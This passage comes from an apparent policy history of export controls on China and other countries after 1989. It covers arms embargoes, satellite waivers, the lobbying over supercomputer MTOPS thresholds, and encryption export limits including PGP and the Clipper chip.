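GAO's review of the arms embargo mentions no American company asking to sell weapons to China, though its auditors were not studying lobbying. The absence is significant because some companies had an interest in both bans. Hughes, Loral, Martin Marietta and Lockheed Martin built satellites that received waivers and also had defence business. Chinese launches could help them sell to a growing world market, while reopening arms sales offered them a few contracts with an army that the Pentagon, their best customer, might one day have to fight.

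Lamb (2005), in *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*, found that this dependence weakened the industry's opposition even to controls on satellites. The satellite makers' parent companies had an "enormous stake" in defence procurement, which discouraged them from actively opposing tighter controls in 1998. They would have been even less likely to oppose a ban on torpedo exports.

Arms makers could correctly have argued that China would buy elsewhere. China itself cancelled the F-8 programme in April 1990 and turned to Moscow. Between 1990 and 1996 Russia and the Soviet Union supplied about 72% of China's imported military equipment, and the Middle East, chiefly Israel, supplied 17%. Weapons had a better claim to relief than satellites on grounds of foreign availability, but relief also depended on someone wanting the sales enough to make that argument.

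### What the comparison cannot settle

Satellites were also less dangerous than weapons, which might explain the waivers even without any lobbying. China's navy could keep a torpedo, take it apart and fire it, while a commercial satellite was supposed to stay under American watch until launch, and many served customers outside China.

The risk was still real, because China launched satellites on rockets derived from its ballistic missiles. Kan reproduces a CIA comparison of 11 kinds of technology in satellite rockets and ballistic missiles. Six were the same, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. In 1998 GAO could not say whether China had benefited militarily from the satellite projects.

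The ban on police equipment helps a little with this problem. The Commerce Department controlled this equipment, which was far less dangerous to the United States than a fighter aircraft, yet the ban on it survived alongside the ban on arms. Presidents who weighed only the threat to American forces should have been willing to lift it. The ban's survival fits the explanation based on civilian customers, because the buyers were police forces rather than businesses. But selling handcuffs or surveillance gear to the government that had crushed the protests would also have embarrassed an American president, as would selling it arms.

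The waivers show only what presidents approved. An arms maker that expected a refusal would not have asked for a waiver, so the absence of requests may mean that firms saw no chance of approval, not that they had no interest in selling. Presidents also had their own reasons for granting satellite waivers. The projects involved friendly countries and international operators, and Washington could offer Beijing waivers in talks on missile sales.

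The comparison supports the view that commercial stakes matter, but it doesn't show how much. Europe's arms embargo is a more informative case, because governments there might really have lifted it and a large customer was waiting.

### Europe's embargo and the Chinese market

On 27 June 1989 the twelve members of the European Community, the European Union's predecessor, declared "an embargo on trade in arms with China". The declaration was not legally binding and did not define "arms", so each government decided for itself what to ban. Britain stopped selling lethal weapons, military aircraft and warships but continued to allow radars and avionics. In 1996 it agreed to supply an airborne early-warning radar that could help China direct its fighters and detect small vessels.

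GAO found no new European contracts for lethal weapons after the declaration. France and Italy delivered missiles, but apparently under older agreements. The declaration's loose wording let governments observe the embargo and still do some business. European defence exports to China rose from €54 million in 2001 to €416 million in 2003.

In October 2003 China publicly asked the EU to end the embargo, and European governments began to reconsider it early the next year, with France and Germany leading the effort. At their December 2004 summit EU leaders reaffirmed their "political will" to work towards lifting the embargo, and most observers expected them to lift it the following spring. Britain had shared American worries about China, but came to support lifting the embargo on the understanding that members would first tighten the EU's code of conduct on arms exports.

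European governments insisted that they did not plan to sell more weapons. They wanted a "strategic partnership" with China and thought it insulting to keep the country in the same category as Burma and Zimbabwe. They also noted that Australia had dropped its embargo in 1992 and Canada had never imposed one. American officials suspected that France and Germany mainly wanted defence contracts, because European arms makers depended more on exports than American ones did and had limited access to the Pentagon's budget.

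Much of what governments hoped to gain from ending the arms ban was civilian trade. Chinese leaders reportedly linked orders for the Airbus A380, a passenger jet, to an end to the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. Governments also hoped for contracts in cars, civil engineering and transport. A buyer as large as China could turn an arms embargo into a problem for companies that had never made a weapon, which gave those companies' governments a reason to oppose it.

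The large defence firms were more cautious. Mike Turner, the head of Britain's BAE Systems, said the company would not risk its business with the US Defense Department for sales to China. Rainer Hertrich, co-president of the aerospace group EADS, said much the same, although EADS was the main owner of Airbus and had reportedly shown interest in ending the embargo. The two European firms behaved as the argument about American arms makers predicts, except that the military customer they wanted to keep was foreign.

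American politicians pressed Europe to keep its arms embargo on China. In May 2004 the House of Representatives passed a provision to impose procurement sanctions on foreign companies that transferred certain military items to China. Joseph Biden, then a senator, called lifting the embargo "a non-starter with Congress". Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, warned that Europe could lose access to American military technology. In February 2005 President George W. Bush argued in Brussels that transfers of European technology to China would upset the balance between China and Taiwan.

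Washington argued that China's human rights record had not improved enough, but on 17 March 2005 it decided not to sponsor a UN resolution criticising that record, citing "some significant steps" by Beijing. Europeans also complained that Washington objected less loudly to Russian and Israeli arms sales to China. The American security argument was stronger, since American forces might have to face whatever Europe sold.

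Beijing then undermined its own campaign by adopting an Anti-Secession Law on 14 March 2005 that threatened "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan moved towards independence. EU officials attributed the delay that followed largely to this law, and Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, said it had created "quite a difficult political environment". American pressure and concern about human rights also made several member states hesitate. Angela Merkel, who became German chancellor in November, was much less enthusiastic about lifting the embargo than her predecessor, Gerhard Schröder.

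All 25 EU members had to agree to end the embargo, so a few reluctant governments were enough to preserve it. The 1989 declaration on China also has no expiry date, whereas other EU embargoes lapse unless members renew them. Governments extended the one on Russia twice in 2025, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade. Army Technology, a trade publication, calls the China embargo the longest-running arms embargo still active.

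The European dispute is a counterexample to the claim that arms embargoes meet little resistance, because two of Europe's most powerful governments spent about two years trying to remove one. But unlike in the disputes over civilian technology, governments led the campaign, partly on behalf of civilian exporters, while leading arms makers declined to risk their American contracts.

### Many embargoes, modest results

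Arms embargoes are much more common than comprehensive trade bans. SIPRI counted 14 United Nations and 22 European Union arms embargoes in force during 2025. No international body imposed an entirely new one that year, though the UN reinstated its embargo on Iran in September. The UN Security Council has imposed comprehensive trade bans on only a few countries, among them Rhodesia in the 1960s and Iraq and Serbia-Montenegro in the 1990s.

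The arms ban on Iraq also outlasted the trade ban. The UN imposed both after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. It lifted the trade sanctions in 2003, after Saddam Hussein's government fell, but kept restrictions on arms. CoCom's members had similarly cut the industrial lists but kept the arms embargo intact.

Such counts show how readily governments adopt arms embargoes but don't measure whether they work. If the Western bans were meant to deny China modern arms, they failed. China imported $5.3 billion of military equipment from 1990 to 1996. Russia agreed to sell it about 50 Su-27 fighters, two destroyers and four submarines, some of them more modern or more lethal than anything Europe had been selling. China bought about $1.2 billion of Russian weapons a year during the 1990s and roughly twice as much a year after 1999.

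The sanctions were no more effective at bringing about reform. China's leaders continued to defend the 1989 use of force and banned public commemoration of the killings. European officials who wanted to lift the embargo doubted that it had made any difference to human rights.

The embargoes did more to limit what Western firms supplied. GAO's experts thought China's only effective ship-to-air missile in 1998 was the French Crotale, so cutting off new orders for such systems hurt the Chinese navy. Some defence analysts credited the European embargo with preventing sales of fighters and submarines. But China had already copied the Crotale, and reportedly an Italian missile, so it had less need for further deliveries.

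Russian arms makers gained most clearly from the Western refusal to sell. When Europe considered returning to the market, President Vladimir Putin said, "The less competitors on the Chinese market, the better."

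## Computers, 1993 to 2002

American arms makers had little to gain from selling to China after 1989, and they did not contest the embargo. Computer makers had customers in almost every country, and the machines they sold to banks and telephone companies could also help design weapons. From 1993 the computer makers pressed for looser rules and mostly got them. Congress tightened the rules in 1997, after American computers were found at Russian and Chinese weapons sites. The companies responded by forming a coalition that worked only on computer exports.

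### MTOPS and the four tiers

Officials set the thresholds in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This measures a machine's theoretical speed, which does not show how fast it will do a particular job. The rating rises almost in proportion to the number of processors. Hoydysh (2000), in *Prepared Testimony of Dan Hoydysh*, gave the Senate the example of a common Intel chip rated at about 1,300 MTOPS. A server with two of these chips rated 2,400, one with four 4,600 and one with eight 9,000. A company might therefore sell a small server freely but need a licence for the same model with more chips.

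Supercomputers had once been easy to control. Johnston (1998) explains in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that the early ones were large and few, and buyers needed long support from the manufacturer, so secret purchases were difficult. Only the United States and Japan made them, and they coordinated their controls from 1984. Under the first President Bush, the two governments agreed to apply special safeguards to any machine above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 1993, engineers' desktop workstations had reached that speed.

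President Clinton announced a new system in October 1995, and it took effect the following January. It sorted countries into four tiers by the risk that a buyer there would use a computer for weapons or pass it on.

| Tier | Countries | Rule from January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia, New Zealand | No licence |
| 2 | South America, South-East Asia, South Africa, parts of Eastern Europe | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
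| 3 | 50 countries, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Practically a ban |

Exporters to Tier 3 countries now had to judge whether a buyer was civilian. A company that thought so could ship a 7,000 MTOPS computer to Russia without a licence. Licences for computer exports fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998).

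### The decontrols of 1993 and 1995

Electronics and computer firms had lobbied hard during the 1992 campaign and Clinton's first year in office. Clinton had criticised Bush for neglecting economic security and had strong support among California's technology companies. The firms' favourite example was Cray, which applied in 1990 to sell a supercomputer to India. The deal collapsed in 1993 after years of review. By then India had built its own supercomputer and was marketing it in competition with Cray. Advocates of tighter controls told Johnston that the delay had held back India's nuclear weapons work, and that India would not have had to build a machine if it could have bought an equivalent elsewhere.

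In the autumn of 1993 the administration announced that it would raise the definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS, but the limit that took effect in 1994 was 1,500. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2003), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, attribute the lower figure to Japan's protest that Washington had acted alone. Johnston attributes it to lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The European Union later complained formally that Washington had not consulted it about another increase. Washington relaxed computer controls first and allies objected to the pace, whereas in CoCom the allies had usually asked for shorter lists and Washington had resisted.

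The administration based its 1995 decision on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The study concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be beyond control by 1997. GAO found no empirical evidence for either figure. The Stanford researchers were also meant to assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, but said the government had too little information for this. The Defense Department made no threat assessment because nobody had asked it to. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS if anything below 4,000 was uncontrollable.

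The study may still have been right despite GAO's criticism, and its forecast of faster and cheaper machines was sound. But the administration had loosened a control without finding out how much that would weaken security.

### How much was technology and how much was policy

The limits rose six more times between October 1995 and January 2002, counting the one that introduced the tiers.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers in Tier 3 (MTOPS) |
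|---|---|---|
| Inherited in January 1993 | 195 (definition of a supercomputer) | same |
| Autumn 1993 | 2,000, cut to 1,500 in 1994 (definition of a supercomputer) | same |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In its last days in office, the Clinton administration merged Tiers 1 and 2 and ended all speed limits on computers exported to countries in those tiers, as the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) records.

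The threshold rose from 195 MTOPS in January 1993 to 85,000 in January 2001. This was a 436-fold increase, equivalent to doubling about every 11 months. Gordon Moore of Intel had observed that chips double in power about every 18 months. At that pace, chips would have become about 40 times as fast over the eight years. A threshold that kept up with them would have reached about 7,900 MTOPS, roughly one-eleventh of the actual figure.

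Nearly all of this difference arose before the end of 1995. By October of that year the threshold had risen 36-fold, while chip speed, at the pace of Moore's law, had risen about 3.5-fold. From then until January 2001 the limit for civilian buyers rose 12-fold and chip speed 11-fold, so the later increases did little more than keep up with technology. The limit for military buyers rose much more, 42-fold over the same period, because Clinton first narrowed the gap between the two limits and then abolished it.

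The early jump partly made up for lost time, since 195 MTOPS was out of date by 1993. That figure was also a general definition, and China and the former Soviet bloc faced stricter limits at the time, so for them the threshold rose more than 436-fold. Moore's law may understate how fast chips improved at the end of the decade. Hoydysh told the Senate that the leading mass-market chip had rated 1,167 MTOPS in March 1999 and that its successor, Intel's Itanium, would rate 5,622 eighteen months later. Under that forecast, a threshold that followed chips from 1993 would have reached about 19,000 by January 2001, still less than a quarter of the actual one. Faster chips therefore account for roughly 60% to 75% of the doublings. The rest came from policy and from the spread of business servers with several chips.

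### The weapons laboratories

In October 1996 Duncan Hunter, a Republican congressman, learned that the administration was considering a licence for Hewlett-Packard to sell a supercomputer to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy. The administration refused that application and a similar one from IBM. Four months later the Russian minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the ministry had American supercomputers. Silicon Graphics, a Californian company, had supplied them for the nuclear weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70 without applying for a licence.

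The computers, rated at about 4,500 MTOPS, could legally be sold to a civilian buyer in Russia but not to a military one, so the legality of the sale depended on what Silicon Graphics knew about its customer. Edward McCracken, the company's head, said that Russian officials had described the work as environmental science, and he admitted "serious judgmental errors". The customer had ordered under its formal name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. Johnston reports that a 1995 Commerce Department handbook for exporters listed that institute as a nuclear weapons design facility, and that the institute's own website mentioned nuclear explosives.

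Sixteen IBM computers reached Arzamas-16, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. After two years of talks, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. In China, investigators found a Sun Microsystems computer at a weapons research institute run by the army. A Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold it without a licence, and it went back to the United States in November 1997. In April 1997 William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's export chief, told Congress that China had 47 American supercomputers.

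Congress added rules to the annual defence authorisation act that November. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to visit every such machine after delivery. To raise the 2,000 MTOPS level, the president had to send Congress a written justification and then wait 180 days.

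The inspections were the weakest part of the controls. China allowed none until June 1998. Inspectors could establish where a computer was but not what it was being used for, because that would have required experts to go through its internal records. By January 2002 the backlog had reached about 700 inspections, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, including some of computers that were by then too slow to need a licence.

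The waiting period hurt the companies most. In September 1999 or soon after, Apple began selling a personal computer, the G4, that was faster than the export limit then in force allowed. Clinton had announced a higher limit in July, but it could not take effect until January, and until then the rules barred G4 sales to more than 50 countries. IBM had the same trouble with a new home computer. Apple used the restriction in an advertisement that showed the G4 surrounded by tanks and presented it as so powerful that the government classed it as a weapon.

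### The computer coalition

Computer firms had worked together on export rules since 1993, but the 180-day wait led them to form an organisation devoted solely to those rules, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. In 2000 its members were five trade associations and ten companies: Apple, Compaq, Dell, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, NCR, Silicon Graphics, Sun and Unisys. Three of these companies had made the computers found at the weapons sites.

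*A Clash Over Export Curbs* (Stone, 1999) reported that the coalition had raised its lobbying budget for 1999 by about $500,000, to $1.5 million. On 8 January about a dozen chief executives flew to Washington, including the heads of Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Unisys. They had lunch with David Dreier, a California Republican who had just become chairman of the House Rules Committee, and he offered to help. But according to a lobbyist, Commerce Secretary William Daley told the executives that they needed a strategy for the coming Cox report on technology transfers to China before they asked for anything else.

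In the summer of 2000 the political scientist Frank Baumgartner interviewed three of the lobbyists. The notes are all titled *Advocate Summary* and give an unusually candid account of how the coalition worked.

In *Advocate Summary* (2000), Chris Hanken of Sun described how the companies shared market data. Each told a law firm in confidence how fast it expected computers to become over the next six months and how many it expected to sell in Tier 3 countries. "We are allies here, but also competitors," Hanken explained. The law firm combined the figures, and the coalition took the totals to the White House, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon. The administration reviewed the limits about every six months and the industry kept doubling its speeds, so the coalition always had another increase to work for, whereas opponents of an ordinary tariff or ban have only one fight.

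Rhett Dawson, who co-chaired the coalition with Hoydysh, ran the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that spent about $3 million a year on lobbying. He had been staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, the kind of committee the coalition most needed to win over. The association published a guide to congressional voting records and warned members in advance which votes it would include. "That really gets their attention," Dawson said in *Advocate Summary* (2000). The coalition also sent every member a press kit shaped like a notebook computer, with the message that yesterday's supercomputer was today's laptop.

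Hoydysh was the only Unisys employee in Washington and worked only on this issue. In *Advocate Summary* (2000), Hoydysh said that the coalition could not give money to campaigns but that its members did. Asked whether the contributions mattered, Hoydysh answered, "Of course it is. It's the only thing," but then also mentioned factories and voters in legislators' districts. The lobbyists worked quietly, as in most of what Wilson called "client politics", and did not try to rouse the public. A grassroots campaign would have been expensive, the subject was complicated, and a public argument about selling supercomputers to China could easily have backfired.

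### What the firms had at stake

Hoydysh told Baumgartner that most information technology companies earned about half their revenue abroad, but that the disputed countries accounted for only about 5% of the market. Congressional opponents sometimes asked why the firms cared so much about 5%, and Hoydysh asked them how they would feel about losing 5% of the military budget. The companies were also looking 10 or 20 years ahead, when they expected China, India and Russia to be huge markets.

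Trade figures support the low estimate. In 2001 American firms exported $957.5 million of computers and components to China, about 3.5% of their worldwide exports of these goods. Licence refusals cost them almost nothing. In fiscal year 2001 the Commerce Department approved 32 computer licences, worth $96.9 million, and denied one, worth $767,000. The companies objected to the delay and paperwork, and to the risk that customers would buy elsewhere to avoid them.

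The coalition's 1999 lobbying budget was small compared with sales to China. At a 10% profit margin, protecting less than 2% of a year's sales at the 2001 level would have covered it. Companies could therefore consider lobbying a sensible expense even if they were uncertain about the Chinese market.

Dawson also gave a reason why computer makers could risk opposing the defence committees. The Pentagon still bought many computers, but increasingly the same ones as everybody else, so the association's members were less focused on the military market than Lockheed and Raytheon were. Some members did build special machines for American nuclear weapons laboratories. The coalition's lobbyists were happy to leave those machines under export control, which cost the companies few sales because hardly anyone else would have ordered one.

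Other industries did less. *Unisys Corporation Advocate Summary* (2001), which records a second interview with Hoydysh by a colleague of Baumgartner's in August 2001, lists chemical, satellite and transport companies among those that might gain from reform but tended to be less active than computer firms. This is a computer lobbyist's opinion, and satellite and machine tool makers did testify and lobby for a new export law, but no other industry had a coalition devoted to a single set of thresholds.

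### The vote of 415 to 8

The coalition first wanted Congress to repeal the 1997 rules, but after meeting determined opposition it sought a shorter wait instead. Hoydysh pointed out to the Senate that Congress allowed itself only 30 days to review the removal of an item from the munitions list, which covers missiles, tanks and warships, but 180 days for a faster computer. Hoydysh went further with Baumgartner and said it was easier to sell some countries weapons than computers. This was untrue for China, since the Tiananmen sanctions still banned arms sales, but the comparison of waiting periods was fair and embarrassing for Congress.

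The lobbyists thought the wait was six months because a period that long nearly always overlapped with Congress's work on the annual defence bill, which has to pass. The armed services committees could then use that bill to block or change an increase they disliked without passing a separate law, though they never overturned one.

The coalition used the same bill. It spent 1999 finding sponsors whom both parties respected, and in 2000 it got identical amendments into the House and Senate versions so that negotiators from the two chambers would have no differences to settle. Dreier, whose committee decides which amendments reach the House floor, sponsored the House amendment with the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. The Armed Services chairman, Floyd Spence, supported it even though he had attacked the 1995 decontrol. The House approved the amendment in May 2000 by 415 votes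 to 8, and in October the waiting period fell to 60 days.

*Computer Export Controls* (Baumgartner, 2005) calls this a "clear partial legislative victory". The companies had told one senator that they wanted 30 days but had accepted 60 as a compromise. The notice rule, the inspections and the speed limits all survived. The lopsided vote is also weak evidence of how many members wanted looser controls, because the amendment let them help a popular industry while keeping their power to review.

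The firms began their campaign by talking about jobs, exports and profits, Dawson said, but found that national security "trumps everything" for a member of Congress. They then took up the Run Faster argument about export profits and research. They also helped start a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, to look for a better way to control computers than counting MTOPS.

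### The opponents' case

Cochran and Fred Thompson, a Tennessee Republican who chaired the Governmental Affairs Committee, led the opposition in the Senate. Outside Congress, the best-known critic was Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons. Milhollin called the 1995 rules a "dishonor system" that rewarded exporters for not looking closely at their customers. He doubted that anyone would have known about the Silicon Graphics sale if the Russian minister had not boasted of it.

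Their strongest evidence came from the Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories. In June 1998, two and a half years after the decontrol took effect, the department finished a study of how faster computers could help other countries' nuclear programmes. It concluded that a beginner needed only personal computers to design a crude bomb. China stood to gain most from faster machines, especially if a treaty banned test explosions, because it could feed data from its past tests into simulations. India and Pakistan had just carried out tests and could now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, well below the limit for civilian buyers.

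The industry replied that computing speed rarely held a weapons programme back. Engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, and by 1999 a single mass-market chip was faster than that. But fast computers were particularly useful to a country that could no longer test nuclear weapons by exploding them.

Hoydysh attributed much of the opposition to Republicans' dislike of Clinton. That may explain some of it, but Thompson was still objecting under George W. Bush. In March 2001 he chaired a hearing on the increase to 85,000 MTOPS, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001). Susan Westin, a GAO witness, testified that Clinton had again failed to assess the military uses of computers at the new level, according to LinuxSecurity's *GAO knocks computer export controls*.

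### Could buyers get the machines elsewhere?

The companies' main argument was foreign availability, but a GAO study ordered by Congress contradicted it. *Export Controls* (1998) found that Tier 3 countries could not buy machines of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS from non-American suppliers without restriction. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide, but two had sold nothing to Tier 3 countries and the third did not provide usable figures. A German firm had made a few such sales, and a British one had never sold a machine outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had their own export controls. Computers built in China, India and Russia were slower, less reliable and few in number.

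American manufacturers told the auditors that they had lost no sales in Tier 3 countries to foreign rivals. Two years later Hoydysh told Baumgartner that they were "losing lots of business". Competition had increased in the meantime, but Hoydysh, as a lobbyist, also had more reason than a sales office to draw attention to losses. The Commerce Department answered GAO by calling foreign availability a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market. This was an odd reply, because the department's own annual report had said six months earlier that effective controls depended on setting limits above foreign availability.

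By 2000 the companies had a better case. Hoydysh listed computer makers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Taiwan that sold servers with two or four chips, and said that five foreign firms planned to use the Itanium. These foreign manufacturers' chips came largely from Intel, a member of the coalition, so the exporters' competitors were to some extent their own customers. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had already complained that the United States was helping to create foreign availability by selling computers and parts. But Intel had more than 50,000 authorised dealers worldwide, and by then nobody could realistically have controlled its chips one by one.

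Buyers could also link ordinary computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that engineers had reached about 70,000 MTOPS with clusters of readily available parts, when the Tier 3 limit was 28,000. It concluded that the controls were ineffective because they applied only to single machines. One Indian computing centre that the US government had listed as a proliferation risk was advertising its own cluster.

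A cluster was still not as good as a supercomputer. Experts at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were much harder to run than to build, since staff had to do by hand what a manufacturer's software would otherwise have done. Intel's chief executive, Andrew Grove, recalled that a large team had taken two and a half years to join 9,000 processors into one machine. Controls could therefore still keep the fastest computers from most buyers for a while. The companies were right that controls could not work below that level, because buyers could assemble the computing power themselves. The companies usually cited foreign competition instead, but foreign manufacturers had taken few of their sales. Hanken already expected buyers to rent computing power over a network rather than assemble it, which would make controls on hardware pointless.

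The last increase shows the risk of relying on the companies' forecasts. In January 2002 President Bush raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, about the speed of a server with 32 Itanium chips. The administration had predicted that such servers would soon be widely available. In August, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticised this justification. IT World Canada reported that the auditors surveyed ten companies, found only one, Unisys, that had such a server, and blamed "inadequate information provided by the computer industry".

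### The law that never passed

The companies also wanted Congress to replace the Export Administration Act, the dual-use export law that had lapsed in 1994. A 1999 bill to do so passed the Senate Banking Committee unanimously. The chairmen of four other committees (Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Governmental Affairs and Intelligence) then used their right to hold it up, and it never reached a floor vote. Senator Michael Enzi of Wyoming introduced a similar bill, S. 149, in January 2001.

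According to Fergusson's *The Export Administration Act* (2003), the companies hoped to gain from the bill, which would have repealed the 1997 rules on computers and freed "mass market" products from controls. These were roughly products that firms sold in large numbers, through many outlets, and that buyers could use with little alteration. Milhollin and other critics argued that almost anything, including equipment for weapons programmes, could meet that standard. Supporters answered that the president could set the exemption aside for national security reasons.

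The coalition wrote to all 535 members of Congress and planned at least one visit to every senator. The Banking Committee approved the bill 19 to 1, and the Bush administration supported it after some changes. The Senate passed it 85 to 14 on 6 September 2001. In August, Hoydysh had predicted that the hardest fight would be in the House Armed Services Committee.

The attacks of 11 September, five days after the Senate vote, made looser controls harder to defend. They cannot fully explain the bill's failure, because the House International Relations Committee had already added 35 amendments on 1 August. In March 2002 the Armed Services Committee voted 44 to 6 for its own version, which required the departments to agree unanimously on licences and so would have let the Pentagon veto any export. The administration strongly opposed both committees' amendments, industry disliked them too, and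 the bill went no further. A Republican White House and a Republican House committee had failed to agree, which also counts against Hoydysh's theory that the problem was Clinton.

The companies did best where the president could act alone. An increase in the computer speed limit took effect unless Congress stopped it, so opponents needed a majority, which they never won. A new export law, however, needed the agreement of several committees, any of which could delay it. Presidents therefore kept raising the limits under emergency powers while the 1997 rules remained in force. In March 2005 Dawson's association still listed export control reform among its main concerns.

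## Encryption software, 1991 to 2000

Software makers fought over export rules for encryption in the same years as computer makers fought over theirs, but much more publicly. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, soldiers, diplomats and spies were almost the only users of strong encryption, and the US government kept it on the munitions list with missiles and tanks. That became harder to justify after 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let strangers exchange secret messages. By the 1980s companies wanted encryption for their office networks.

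According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the controls had two purposes. They delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad, and they let the government learn how each product worked, since firms had to explain this to get a licence.

### The 40-bit limit

An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An eavesdropper who tries them one by one will, on average, have to test half of them to find the right one. In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could move to the less strict Commerce list if they used one of two approved ciphers. Stronger products generally stayed on the munitions list. The National Research Council looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit figure, found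 none, and concluded that it was probably a political compromise.

In the summer of 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. By January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could break one in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, presented a machine built for code-breaking that had cost less than $250,000. The table applies the speeds of the last two machines to three key lengths. It ignores differences between ciphers, which change the figures somewhat.

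| Key length | Possible keys | Average search, student's computer (830,000 keys a second) | Average search, EFF's machine (88 billion keys a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 8 days | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 1,400 years | 5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10²⁴ years | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

Longer keys cost almost nothing extra to use. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) calculated that a $400 circuit card could find a 40-bit key in five hours, at about eight cents a key. They recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 for new systems. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, had hired them to make the estimate (IEEE, *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security*, 1996). They were right that 40 bits offered almost no protection,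 but their figures for 56-bit keys were somewhat alarmist. They expected $300,000 of custom chips to find one in three hours, while EFF's slightly cheaper machine would have needed nearly five days on average.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

The first well-known challenge to the controls came from Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no export sales to lose. In 1991 he released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting e-mail and files. Someone else posted it on an internet discussion group, and copies soon went abroad, although Zimmermann had warned people not to download it outside the United States. The Justice Department investigated him for about three years for possible export violations and closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

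The National Research Council saw some logic in the investigation, even though it looked like harassment. Twenty million copies of a good encryption program abroad might threaten national security, while two copies would not, and officials had no legal way to limit a program's popularity except by controlling its export.

In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which government engineers had designed to give telephones strong encryption while still allowing wiretaps. Two federal agencies would each keep half of every chip's key and give their halves to police who had legal authority. Using the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough Clipper phones to make it a standard.

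*Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only two of the 320 public comments on the Clipper chip plan were favourable. By March 1994 a poll had found that 80% of Americans opposed it. That June Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the chip's encryption while disabling police access, and the chip was never widely adopted.

The administration soon linked Clipper to export controls. In August 1995 it offered to lift them for software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved third party held copies of the keys. Software firms could get looser export rules only by selling products whose encryption the police could unlock, which foreign customers had little reason to buy.

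### Firms, cryptographers and civil-liberties groups

The computer makers lobbied quietly, but the encryption campaign needed publicity and had a much more varied membership. In May 1993 the Digital Privacy and Security Working Group wrote to President Clinton about the Clipper chip on behalf of privacy advocates and companies including Apple, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Lotus, Microsoft and Sun. In January 1994 more than three dozen cryptographers, security experts and privacy advocates signed a letter opposing the chip. One electronic petition gathered over 50,000 signatures, a very large number for the internet at the time.

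The alliance between companies and civil-liberties groups was sometimes uneasy. AT&T belonged to the working group but had also agreed to put Clipper chips in its phones, so the Cypherpunks, a loose network of programmers who campaigned for privacy, planned to boycott the company. Companies mainly wanted sales, and the National Research Council thought they would make some concessions to the police if customers would accept them. Civil-liberties groups objected in principle to the government holding keys. The two sides could work together because both opposed the export limit and the administration's condition for lifting it.

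The 40-bit limit also affected American users because it weakened products sold in the United States and could expose their credit card numbers. Limits on selling fast servers to Russia did not slow down American computers. American law allowed any strength of encryption at home, but the industry made about half its sales abroad, and supporting two versions of a program was expensive. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys in American shops, but most Americans used the downloadable version, which had weaker encryption because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit component, which American buyers could replace with a stronger one, though many would not bother.

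Banks had less reason to campaign, because officials had largely exempted them. Software made only for banking transactions could use keys of any length, and banks usually received licences for strong encryption in their own communications. Even so, when an American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China, officials treated the product as an arms export to China because encryption was on the munitions list. The State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract.

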